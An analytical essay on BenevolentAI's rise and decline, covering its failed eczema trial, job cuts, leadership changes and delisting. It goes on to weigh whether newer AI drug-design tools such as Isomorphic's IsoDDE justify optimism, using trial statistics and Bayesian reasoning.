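The collaboration with AstraZeneca brought BenevolentAI about £32 million between 2019 and mid-2024. AstraZeneca had the expertise to judge the work, and its decision to renew suggests that it found the work useful, though it had also bought shares in BenevolentAI and so wasn't entirely neutral. The income covered only a small part of BenevolentAI's costs. From 2019 to 2021, AstraZeneca contributed £14.9 million, while BenevolentAI spent £136 million on research and development.

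AstraZeneca accepted targets that it thought were worth studying, but acceptance doesn't show that acting on a target helps patients. BenevolentAI's September 2024 report describes the work as in its final phase and mentions no drug from it in human trials. This isn't a failure in itself, since AstraZeneca accepted the first target only in 2021, but it means the collaboration had produced no evidence for the promise of higher clinical success rates.

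### The stock market listing

Odyssey Acquisition was a shell company that had raised €300 million from investors in July 2021 to merge with a private European company, which would then take over its listing on the Amsterdam stock exchange. The merger agreement valued BenevolentAI at €1.1 billion before the new investment and up to €1.5 billion (about £1.26 billion) after it.

Odyssey's shareholders could ask for their money back instead of joining the merger, and BenevolentAI (2022) reported that they had returned 25.1 million shares, about 84% of those sold to the public. Such withdrawals were common in mergers of this kind in 2022, so they are weak evidence of what investors thought of the science. AstraZeneca, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and others put in new money, and the deal raised €225 million before costs, according to BenevolentAI (2022). The partners had hoped for up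 to €390 million after costs. At the €10 a share that the new investors paid, the remaining shares were still worth €1.2 billion (just over £1 billion).

BenevolentAI's shares began trading on 25 April 2022. The company ended that year with £130 million in cash, after an operating loss of £95 million excluding merger costs. It had 15 named drug programmes, four more than at the start of the year, and more than ten exploratory ones.

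On 16 March 2023, less than three weeks before the eczema result, the company published its plans for the year. It would start four new drug discovery programmes, bring one or two candidates to the point of applying for human trials, and sign another partner. If the eczema trial went well, it would license out BEN-2293 in the second half of the year. Shields wrote that 2023 had "the potential to be a breakthrough year for BenevolentAI".

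## What happened to BenevolentAI from 2023, and what does its case show?

On 5 April 2023, less than three weeks after Shields wrote of a possible breakthrough year, BenevolentAI (2023) announced that its eczema drug BEN-2293 was safe but had reduced neither itch nor inflammation. By the end of May it had dropped the drug and announced up to 180 job cuts. The company lost most of its value and gave up many of its plans, but it stayed in business, and its shares traded in Amsterdam for almost two more years.

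### The eczema trial

In the first of the trial's two parts, 32 patients used a placebo or an ointment containing the drug at 0.25% or 1% for one or two weeks, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register (2023). When one patient's liver enzymes rose, the company tightened its rules for stopping the trial, then went ahead with the 1% ointment twice a day.

The second part was the Phase IIa trial, with 91 people aged 18 to 65 who had mild to moderate eczema. They first used placebo for about three days without knowing it. The protocol excluded anyone whose itch improved by three points or more during that time, because people who respond strongly to placebo make a drug's effect harder to see. Then 49 patients used the 1% ointment and 42 used placebo, twice a day for 28 days. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. Eighty patients finished the trial.

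BEN-2293 met the trial's main goal, which was safety, but an ointment that did nothing would probably have met it too. The two secondary goals tested whether the drug worked, using patients' own ratings of itch and the Eczema Area and Severity Index (EASI), a score that combines how much skin is affected with how bad it looks. The share of patients who improved was not significantly higher with the drug on either measure. The announcement doesn't give the shares.

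A trial of this size could reliably detect only a large benefit. If about half of all patients improve, the difference it has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/42)) ≈ 0.29

or 29 percentage points. For example, 35% of patients might improve on placebo and 64% on the drug. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

BenevolentAI reported that the drug's effect on the EASI score seemed to be larger in patients with more eczema, and it expected a real benefit in people with at least 20% of their skin affected. The p-values for this pattern were between 0.02 and 0.05, which would normally count as significant. But if analysts divide patients in ten unrelated ways, a useless drug has a 40% chance of producing at least one result below 0.05. The company didn't state in its announcement how many divisions it tried.

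A change to the trial's entry rules is also a reason to take the pattern seriously. In December 2021 the company lowered the minimum area of skin affected by eczema from 5% to 1%. People with so little eczema start with a low EASI score and have little room to improve, which could have hidden a modest effect. Another trial in people with more severe eczema would have been a reasonable next step, but seven weeks after reporting the results, the company decided to spend no more on the drug.

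### The cuts of May 2023

Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI makes deep cuts after midphase flop* reports that the company planned to cut up to 180 jobs, having had 363 permanent employees earlier that year. It also reduced its laboratory space. It planned to save £45 million, including £32 million from drug programmes and staff. BioSpace's *BenevolentAI Cuts Workforce, Pipeline in Strategic Realignment* reports that the chief financial officer, Nicholas Keher, also left.

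The actual cuts seem to have been smaller. In September, BenevolentAI reported that its headcount had fallen by about 30% and that it expected to have around 260 employees at the end of the year, about 100 fewer than 363. The 260 included people it had kept on to work for a new partner.

The company's plans for 2023, which it had published in March, fared better than one might expect.

| Plan for 2023 | What happened |
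|---|---|
| License out BEN-2293 if the trial went well | The trial failed and the company dropped the drug |
| Add at least four drug programmes (Fierce Biotech gives the target as four to six) | The company paused more than ten programmes and concentrated on five |
| Bring one or two candidates to the point of applying for human trials | BEN-28010, a brain tumour drug, reached that point |
| Sign another partner | Merck KGaA signed in September |

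BenevolentAI achieved two of its four aims in the year of its best-known failure. It missed the aim that depended directly on the eczema drug and the one that needed spare money.

### The Merck KGaA deal

On 20 September, BenevolentAI (2023) announced an agreement with Merck KGaA, a German company separate from the American Merck. It covers drug candidates for three targets, one each in cancer, neurology and immunology. The deal was worth up to $594 million, but only a "low double-digit million dollar" payment was due on signing. If that payment was $15 million, it was about 2.5% of the maximum. The rest depends on drugs reaching agreed stages of discovery, development and sale.

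Merck, a large drug company, was willing to pay for BenevolentAI's work less than six months after the failed trial, which is a point in the technology's favour. But the work runs from the search for molecules that bind to a target to the preclinical stage, so Merck was paying mainly for help in designing molecules. The deal is little evidence of whether BenevolentAI's software is good at choosing targets.

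The deal also didn't replace the income from AstraZeneca, which was falling. Revenue dropped from £10.6 million in 2022 to £7.3 million in 2023.

### BEN-8744, the drug that passed Phase I

After the eczema failure, BenevolentAI's most advanced drug was BEN-8744, a pill for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the large bowel. The drug blocks the enzyme PDE10. According to BenevolentAI's *Unaudited preliminary results for the year ended 31 December 2023* (2024), the company's software proposed PDE10 as a target when nobody had linked it to the disease, and tests on tissue outside the body then supported the choice. PDE10 is also active in the brain, so the chemists designed the drug to stay out of the brain.

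The first healthy volunteers took BEN-8744 in August 2023. In March 2024, BenevolentAI (2024) announced that the trial had met its main objective, and there were no serious adverse events at any dose. The chemists had set out to avoid side effects in the central nervous system, and they evidently succeeded, since Richards (2024) reports in *Benevolentai’s BEN-8744 shows promise in ulcerative colitis* that the volunteers had none.

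The project also gives a rough measure of BenevolentAI's speed. The company chose the candidate in September 2021, two years after the programme began, and started the human trial almost two years later. The total of about four years is one to two years less than ITIF's estimate of five to six years for discovery and preclinical testing. That saving is close to the one Jayatunga and colleagues found when they reconstructed the timelines of AI projects, but the project took much longer than Insilico's 30 months for rentosertib. Like most such figures, BenevolentAI's comes from a project that the company had a reason to publicise.

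BenevolentAI wrote that the discovery of BEN-8744 "validates" its ability to find new targets. The trial found the drug safe, as BEN-2293 had been, but it couldn't show that the target was right because nobody in it had colitis. Judging the software requires knowing whether blocking PDE10 helps patients, and only a Phase II trial can begin to show that.

### Four leaders in thirteen months

Shields stepped down as chief executive on 21 September 2023, the day after the Merck deal was announced. The chairman, François Nader, took over until January 2024, when Joerg Moeller, formerly of Bayer and LEO Pharma, became chief executive. In his first annual results that March, Moeller promised at least one new collaboration and at least one licensing deal during 2024.

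Kenneth Mulvany, the founder, had left the board when the company went public but still owned more than 23% of it. According to pharmaphorum's *BenevolentAI CEO steps down as founders make a comeback*, his complaints included cost management, strategy and governance. In April 2024 he forced out Nader and three other directors, as BusinessCloud reported. That month the company announced more job cuts and the closure of its US office. On 17 October Moeller left after nine months, and Mulvany became executive chairman.

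Most of the fall in BenevolentAI's share price came before Mulvany took charge. The shares had fallen by more than 90% by April 2024, when the company was worth about £84 million, and by about 92% by November. pharmaphorum's *Mulvany hits the reset button at BenevolentAI* gives a price of €0.71 in December, compared with the €10 that the new investors had paid in 2022. At that price the company was worth about €99 million, much the same as in April.

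The company was also running out of money. The table combines BenevolentAI's own figures with mid-2024 figures from Edison Group, which publishes research on listed companies.

| Date | Cash | How long the company expected it to last |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | £130.2 million | into the last quarter of 2024 |
| June 2023 | £84.3 million | at least mid-2025 |
| December 2023 | £72.9 million | at least mid-2025 |
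| June 2024 | £38.1 million | late in the third quarter of 2025 |

### Back to selling technology, and off the stock market

On 11 December 2024, BenevolentAI (2024) announced what it called a return to its founding mission. It planned to turn its software into separate products for other drug companies, find partners for its own early drugs sooner, and cut more jobs. It was also considering leaving the stock market. Together, these steps were meant to make its money last into 2027.

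In the first half of 2024, BenevolentAI's cash fell by £34.8 million, or £5.8 million a month. For the remaining £38.1 million to last even until January 2027, its cash could fall by only about £1.3 million a month on average, less than a quarter of that rate. New income could allow some more spending, but a company on that budget can't pay for many trials of its own.

The company had also planned to sell software before. Its May 2023 plan included a technology division, and by that September potential customers were trying two products, a chat tool for questions about biomedical data and a browser extension for reading papers. In March 2024 the company was still assessing whether there was a market for them. Mulvany said in December that AI had become "a fundamental expectation" in drug research. That may be true, but it also means customers have other suppliers, and many large drug companies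 have built similar tools themselves.

In February 2025, BenevolentAI (2025) proposed leaving the Amsterdam exchange because the cost of the listing outweighed the benefits. Shareholders approved the plan on 12 March with over 95% of the vote. According to BenevolentAI's *Result of Extraordinary General Meeting and Delisting from Euronext Amsterdam*, the listed company merged into a private one, Osaka Holdings, and ceased to exist that day. Osaka Holdings then took the name BenevolentAI. The shares left the exchange on 13 March, according to Simply Wall St.

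BenevolentAI's business carried on in private hands rather than going bankrupt. Business Weekly's *BenevolentAI delists and merges with Osaka Holdings* reports that all the assets, debts and obligations passed to the new company. A private company doesn't have to tell the stock market about its trials or its cash, and there seems to have been no news since March 2025 of a Phase II trial or a licensing deal for BEN-8744, which BenevolentAI had described in December 2024 as ready for Phase II. The company may have found a partner without announcing it, or shelved the drug for lack of money.

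### Wrong target, or too little drug in the skin?

The simplest explanation for the failed trial is that blocking Trk receptors does little for eczema. Other companies' experience offers some support. Fierce Biotech notes that the now-defunct Creabilis tested a drug against TrkA in eczema more than a decade ago. BioCentury's *Sienna planning Phase III trials of pegcantratinib in psoriasis* reports that a topical TrkA blocker also failed to reduce itch in a 12-week trial of 208 people with psoriasis. This evidence is only suggestive, because psoriasis is a different disease and BEN-2293 blocks all three Trk receptors.

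The Creabilis trial also makes the software's suggestion look less original. BenevolentAI built its knowledge graph partly from published papers, and companies publish their reasons for trying a drug more reliably than they report its failure. A program that learns from these papers could easily give a high rank to a target that someone has already tried without success. It is not known whether this happened with Trk.

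The other explanation is that the target was right but too little of the drug reached it. Skin is a good barrier, and BenevolentAI had designed the drug so that little of it would enter the rest of the body. The trial didn't test an ointment stronger than 1%, so it can't show whether a higher dose would have worked better. The psoriasis drug was also applied to the skin, so the same problem could account for both failures.

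Skin samples could distinguish between the two explanations. The target would be wrong if the drug had blocked the receptors without improving the eczema, while the ointment would be at fault if the samples showed no sign of the drug acting. The protocol provided for skin biopsies in the second part of the trial to look for such signs, but the April announcement doesn't mention the biopsies.

A wrong target seems somewhat more likely than poor skin penetration, given the earlier attempts, but the evidence is thin. The software proposed the target, so a wrong one would count against BenevolentAI's main claim to expertise. Poor skin penetration would reflect less on the AI, because the knowledge graph wasn't meant to solve problems of chemistry and formulation.

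### Why one failure did so much damage

Phase II failures are common, and most drug companies survive them. BenevolentAI was vulnerable because it spent far more than it earned. In 2022 it spent about £72 million on research and development alone, nearly seven times its revenue. A licensing deal for BEN-2293 was its best chance of new money in 2023.

BenevolentAI built an organisation large enough for several successes before it had its first. Most of its money probably went on more than 300 employees, two sets of premises in Britain, an American office and over 20 drug programmes, rather than on running its own trials. Its four-week trial of an ointment in 91 people was small by the industry's standards, though the published accounts don't separate the cost of that trial from other spending.

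The way BenevolentAI went public made things worse. Its merger with Odyssey raised at least €165 million less than the partners had hoped, because most of Odyssey's shareholders took their money back. At BenevolentAI's 2022 rate of spending, the missing money would have funded the company for another year and a half to two years, perhaps long enough to get first results on whether BEN-8744 worked in patients.

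The listing may also explain part of the fall in the share price, because the partners had negotiated the company's value when investors were still keen on mergers with shell companies. Fierce Biotech reports that the shares fell by 79% in the year to May 2023, and many of those months came before the trial result. Comparing BenevolentAI with other drug companies that listed the same way at the same time, but had no failed trial, would show how much of the fall was due to the market.

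These explanations are compatible. Either Trk inhibition or the ointment meant to deliver it failed to help patients. High costs and a disappointing listing then left the company little time to recover. A richer company with the same software and failed drug would probably still be testing its next drug. Exscientia and Recursion, for example, both continued after dropping drugs they had promoted heavily.

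### How little one failure proves

BenevolentAI's collapse is a memorable story, but it is weak evidence about AI drug discovery in general. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how weak:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a failure if the claim is true) / (chance of a failure if it is false)

If AI-discovered drugs pass Phase II 40% of the time, the rate in BCG's small sample, each has a 60% chance of failing. If they pass 29% of the time, like other drugs, the chance is 71%. One failure therefore multiplies the odds of the higher pass rate by 0.60 / 0.71, or about 0.85. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their belief in the higher one from 50% to 46%.

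A failure would be more telling if the claim were bolder.

| Claimed success rate in Phase II | Factor for one failure | Belief after one failure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.85 | 46% |
| 60% | 0.56 | 36% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 22% |
| 95% | 0.07 | 7% |

BenevolentAI did not put a number on the higher success rate it promised, so the claim was almost impossible to refute with one trial and hard to confirm. In the first row, a single success would have raised belief in the claim from 50% to only 58%. It would take 14 consecutive failures to reduce the odds of the 40% claim by a factor of ten.

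The job cuts, the share price and the delisting add little to the evidence against the technology. They followed partly from the company's finances and partly from the same failed trial, so counting them separately would count the trial twice. People also write about BenevolentAI because it did badly, just as they write about rentosertib because it has done well so far, and cases chosen for their outcomes are a poor guide to the average.

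None of this means that investors overreacted. They were valuing one company, not estimating the success rate of AI-discovered drugs, and that company had lost its most advanced drug and its hope of a licensing deal in the same morning.

### Which of the company's claims were wrong

Some of BenevolentAI's claims were specific enough to be proven wrong. It had called BEN-2293 "best in class", but in the trial the drug did no better than placebo on either measure of eczema.

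The company also aimed to launch its first product in the second half of the 2020s, which is now close to impossible with a drug of its own. DiMasi and colleagues put the average time from the start of Phase II to approval at 77 months. At that pace, even if BEN-8744 had entered Phase II in December 2024, when the company called it ready, approval would have come in the spring of 2031.

Moeller's promises for 2024 seem to have failed too. Euronext's *Company press releases* lists BenevolentAI's announcements up to 11 December that year, and none reports a new collaboration or licensing deal.

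Peter Allen, the deputy chairman, also made an unsupported claim in that announcement, crediting the technology with finding "a previously unknown disease mechanism that led to an FDA-approved drug". He can only have meant baricitinib, which was already on sale for arthritis, and nobody has shown that the new mechanism is why it helps COVID-19 patients.

BenevolentAI's most important claim, a higher probability of clinical success, has been neither proven nor refuted. The company took one drug of its own into Phase II, which is far too few to measure a success rate. It repeated the claim in the standard company description at the end of its press release of 5 April 2023, which reported that BEN-2293 had failed, and again that September. By March 2024 it had replaced the claim with a more modest statement that it was "well-positioned to identify and accelerate novel drug discovery".

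## Is it too early to judge?

BenevolentAI gave BEN-2293 to its first patient in February 2021, five months before Google DeepMind put AlphaFold2's predictions online. Supporters of AI drug discovery can make the same point about most of the drugs that have succeeded or failed so far. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies designed the AI-discovered drugs now in late trials with tools from about 2018 to 2022.
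2. Today's tools are much stronger.
3. Trials take years, so no drug designed with today's tools has results in patients yet.
4. The current record therefore understates what AI can do.

The dates are right. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico had chosen rentosertib by February 2021. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the tools have improved at addressing the problems that make drugs fail, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

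### A drug that starts in 2026

Suppose a company begins work on a new drug on 1 January 2026. The table uses DiMasi and colleagues' average lengths for the trials and the regulatory review. The first column allows 30 months for the work before trials, the time Insilico needed for rentosertib, and the second allows five and a half years, the middle of ITIF's range. In the last column the drug is ready for human trials on the first day, which no software could achieve.

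| Step | Search as fast as rentosertib's | Conventional search | No search at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I begins | July 2028 | July 2031 | January 2026 |
| Phase II begins | February 2030 | February 2033 | August 2027 |
| Phase III begins | September 2032 | September 2035 | March 2030 |
| Company applies for approval | March 2035 | March 2038 | September 2032 |
| Approval | July 2036 | July 2039 | January 2034 |

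The fast project would have Phase II results by about September 2032. Even the impossible project in the last column would not have them until about 2030.

Rentosertib's history suggests that these averages aren't too pessimistic. It took 55 months to get from the start of Phase I to the first dose in Phase III, compared with 50 months in the averages, even though Insilico skipped a Phase IIb trial. So the optimists are right that nobody can judge the tools of 2026 by results in patients yet.

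### What Isomorphic's new system can predict

The most impressive new tool belongs to Isomorphic Labs, the sister company of Google DeepMind that Demis Hassabis founded in 2021 and still runs. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) presented its drug design engine, IsoDDE, with results on four tasks:

- **Placing a small molecule in a protein's pocket.** On the cases least like its training data, IsoDDE was right about half the time and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The gap was smaller for familiar structures.
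- **Predicting how an antibody attaches to its target.** IsoDDE produced a highly accurate structure 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3.
- **Predicting how tightly a molecule binds.** IsoDDE did better than free energy perturbation, the physics method behind zasocitinib, and it didn't need an experimental structure of the protein to start from.
- **Finding pockets.** Given only the sequence of cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins, IsoDDE located a hidden pocket that researchers had recently found by experiment. For 15 years they had believed there was only one main way to drug it.

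All four tests concern structure or binding, and none involved a patient. Outside scientists were still impressed. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He thought its results on unfamiliar molecules were the hardest to achieve. But Isomorphic has not released the system or its methods, so nobody outside the company can try it on proteins they choose.

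### Open models and unfamiliar proteins

Researchers can check the open models, some of which are improving quickly. OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 led by AlQuraishi's group, came out in October 2025. Companies may use OpenFold3, but not AlphaFold 3, to develop drugs, as Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains.

*Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), from Aureka AI Research, describes another open model, OpenDDE. The team tested it on 164 newly published structures of antibodies attached to their targets. OpenDDE got the contact surface at least roughly right in 66% of cases, and the next best model in 51%. The team calls this IsoDDE-level accuracy, although its own comparison still shows a gap between OpenDDE and IsoDDE.

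Tests of how well AI predicts binding strength are less encouraging. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) examined two open models, Boltz-2 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nesso-1 from Recursion, and grouped proteins by how many related structures were already in public archives. The correlation between Nesso-1's predictions and measured binding strength was about 0.5 for proteins with hundreds of related structures and about 0.1 for those with none.

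For proteins with few known relatives, a much simpler model that had not been trained on their families did better than Nesso-1 (0.41 against 0.32). The simpler model also scored higher than Boltz-2, but that sample was too small to rule out chance. In another test, on 643 compounds and a single target, ranking the compounds by weight alone worked almost as well as Nesso-1 and better than Boltz-2. Heavier molecules tend to bind more tightly, so a chemist gains little from a model that can't beat ranking by weight.

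New drug projects often begin with this kind of unfamiliar protein, so the result casts serious doubt on the claim that today's tools are much stronger. The question remains open because Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues couldn't test IsoDDE, which Isomorphic says has improved most on unfamiliar molecules. Part of the weakness also seems fixable. When the researchers gave Boltz-2 the sequences of related proteins from other species, it placed molecules correctly in 46% of the unfamiliar proteins, up from 2% without them.

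### From binding to benefit

Even a perfect prediction of binding would leave open whether the drug helps anyone. Dubach, in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, a blog post, puts the correlation between predicted and measured binding at 0.85 for IsoDDE and 0.78 for the physics method. Suppose, purely for illustration, that binding strength has a correlation of 0.3 with how much patients benefit, and that the software's score is related to benefit only through binding. The correlation between the score and the benefit is then the product of the two numbers:

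- physics method: 0.78 × 0.3 ≈ 0.23
- IsoDDE: 0.85 × 0.3 ≈ 0.26

A large improvement in predicting binding only slightly improves the prediction of benefit. Choosing a target for which the second correlation is 0.4 would raise the result to 0.34, a much bigger gain. None of the tests described so far measured progress in choosing targets.

### Agents that plan experiments

Other new tools take over some of chemists' planning. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent built on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. A chemist states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the modelling programs, runs them on whole collections of molecules, reviews the results and decides what to do next.

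The agent proposed molecules that were chemically different from those found in an earlier search led by experts, with competitive docking scores, which are a program's estimates of how well a molecule fits a pocket. It also had the highest average score on a set of 22 tasks judged by another AI model. Both tests suggest that the agent could save chemists a lot of work, but they were run entirely on computers and don't show that its molecules bind to anything.

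Google has connected AI agents to a liquid-handling robot. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026) describes in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* how the agents design molecules, plan an experiment, read the results and change the next round. In a test with the protein myoglobin, the system seemed to find a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that it didn't really recognise the target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. This is laboratory evidence, but it only covers binding, and Google calls the system a research prototype. Scientists check the designs and supervise the robot.

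Marinka Zitnik, who studies AI for biomedicine, explains why AI's progress in other fields may not carry over to biology. In mathematics, a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost, so AI can generate huge numbers of solutions and keep the good ones. In biology, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but calls the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

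### Isomorphic's first trial

Isomorphic had not begun a human trial by 17 November 2026, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). That was almost a year after the company's first target date.

In January 2025 Hassabis said at Davos that he hoped to have Isomorphic Labs' first drugs in human trials by the end of the year. *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) also reports his aim of cutting drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months". That July the company's president, Colin Murdoch, said it was preparing for human trials, according to *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* (Nolan, 2025). No trial had begun by the end of 2025. *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (Reuters, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026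 Hassabis gave the end of 2026 as the new date.

In May he told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant preclinical work, according to Quartz (2026). That would be an easy slip, but he gave this explanation 16 months after the original statement, and Murdoch had talked about human trials in between. In its November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" in cancer and immunology but didn't name a drug, publish the data or give a date for a trial.

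A one-year delay is common in drug development and doesn't mean the molecules are poor, but it does weaken the claim about speed. Isomorphic is five years old, and ITIF estimates that ordinary discovery and preclinical work takes five to six years. The comparison is a little unfair because Isomorphic spent much of that time building its software. Still, the company has perhaps the best design tools in the world and hasn't yet shown that they get a drug to patients any sooner.

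### What the investment shows

Investors are nevertheless very confident. Isomorphic raised $5 billion in November 2026, after $2.1 billion in May and $600 million in 2025. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotech that year and that the second came during a sell-off of technology shares. pharmaphorum puts the company's value at an estimated $50 billion.

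Smaller companies have raised money too. Enveda, which uses AI to search for drugs in plants and other organisms, raised $311 million in September, and Basecamp Research raised $140 million, according to pharmaphorum's *AI specialists Enveda and Basecamp rake in the cash* (2026). Venture capital firms have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, according to Primack and Rychlewski's Axios article *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026).

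These sums reflect investors' expectations, and investors may pay a high price even when they think success is unlikely. Suppose Isomorphic would be worth $500 billion if its technology transformed medicine and nothing if it didn't. With a 10% chance of success, $50 billion would be a fair price. Early investors can also profit by selling their shares long before any drug works. BenevolentAI was valued at up to €1.5 billion in 2022, with AstraZeneca among its backers.

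Drug companies know more about the science than most investors, and in these deals they have made most of the money depend on results. Eli Lilly gave Isomorphic $45 million upfront in 2024 and promised up to $1.7 billion more if the work reaches agreed milestones. Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront, with up to $1.2 billion to follow. The upfront payments are about 3% of each maximum, much the same as in BenevolentAI's deal with Merck KGaA. Headlines usually give the maximum, but the drug companies won't pay most of it if the drugs fail.

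Lilly was also one of the main investors when Insilico raised about $293 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange in December 2025, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*.

Novartis's decision to expand its work with Isomorphic is probably better evidence than any of these sums, because its scientists had seen results that outsiders haven't. Dubach reports that after a year of working together, Novartis doubled the number of projects to six on the same financial terms. But AstraZeneca also renewed its agreement with BenevolentAI after seeing the work, and no drug from that collaboration is known to have reached patients.

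### The sceptics' replies

Sceptics point out that the industry promised quick results. Primack and Rychlewski quote the 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues, which notes that many supporters of AI "have claimed these timelines will be meaningfully shortened". It is therefore awkward for supporters to ask for another ten years. This objection is fair against Hassabis's "weeks or months" and BenevolentAI's "more effective medicines, faster", but weaker against Insilico, whose main claim is about how quickly it can find a drug candidate.

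Koller raises a more basic objection, that better molecules can't make up for poor knowledge of disease. AlphaFold2 has already hugely improved the prediction of protein structures. Hill and Stein found no clear rise in early drug testing on the proteins it newly covered, but their estimate was very uncertain. Data on how cells behave are harder to use than data on protein structures. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the cell data for machine learning, or whether it can be done.

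The optimists have a good answer to part of this. Genetic evidence links some proteins to disease, but chemists have found nowhere on them for a drug to bind. If IsoDDE can find hidden pockets in these proteins, companies could pursue well-supported targets instead of competing over the easy ones. Better chemistry would then improve the choice of targets, and so the odds of success in Phase II. Dubach calls the idea that better structural models could lead to more effective drugs "plausible but unproven", which seems right.

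Two investors gave Axios different views in September 2026. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects AI to "fundamentally disrupt the industry", but only once there are more data on cells and populations and, eventually, quantum computers. He also wants regulators to move faster. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital thinks the biggest costs are in Phase II and III trials. He fears that AI will mostly help with easier tasks, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA, and thinks it won't do the hard work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients.

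Design software improves every year and trials take about a decade, so the drugs with final results will always come from old tools. Optimists could therefore have said in 2020 that it was too early to judge, and they will still be able to say so in 2035. Their argument is useful only if they say which results would change their minds.

### Results that would count against each side

The claim that today's tools are stronger can be tested within months, without waiting for trials. Isomorphic could let outside scientists run IsoDDE on proteins with few known relatives and compare its predictions with unpublished measurements. If IsoDDE did far better than the simple models in *MIRAGE*, sceptics would have to accept that the chemistry has improved a great deal, but if it did no better, the optimists would lose much of their case.

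An approval of zasocitinib in March 2027 shouldn't change either side's view much, since software didn't choose its target. Rentosertib's Phase III results, expected in late 2029, matter more. Success would be evidence against the view that software can't find a useful new target. If the trial fails, optimists could fairly reply that the software dated from around 2020, but they would lose their best example.

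The most important evidence will be the Phase II success rate of drugs designed with the new tools. It would take around 140 completed programmes to distinguish a true rate of 40% from the ordinary 29%, but only about 18 if the true rate were 60%. People who expect AI to transform medicine are predicting something like the larger improvement, so their prediction can be tested much sooner.

On the timeline above, a first group of 18 drugs could finish Phase II by about 2032. Around five would pass at the ordinary success rate, and around 11 at a rate of 60%. Five passes would count heavily against the optimists and 11 against the sceptics, provided the drugs didn't all aim at targets that other companies had already proved in patients. Somebody would have to publish the list of drugs before their trials began, so that neither side could choose the examples afterwards.
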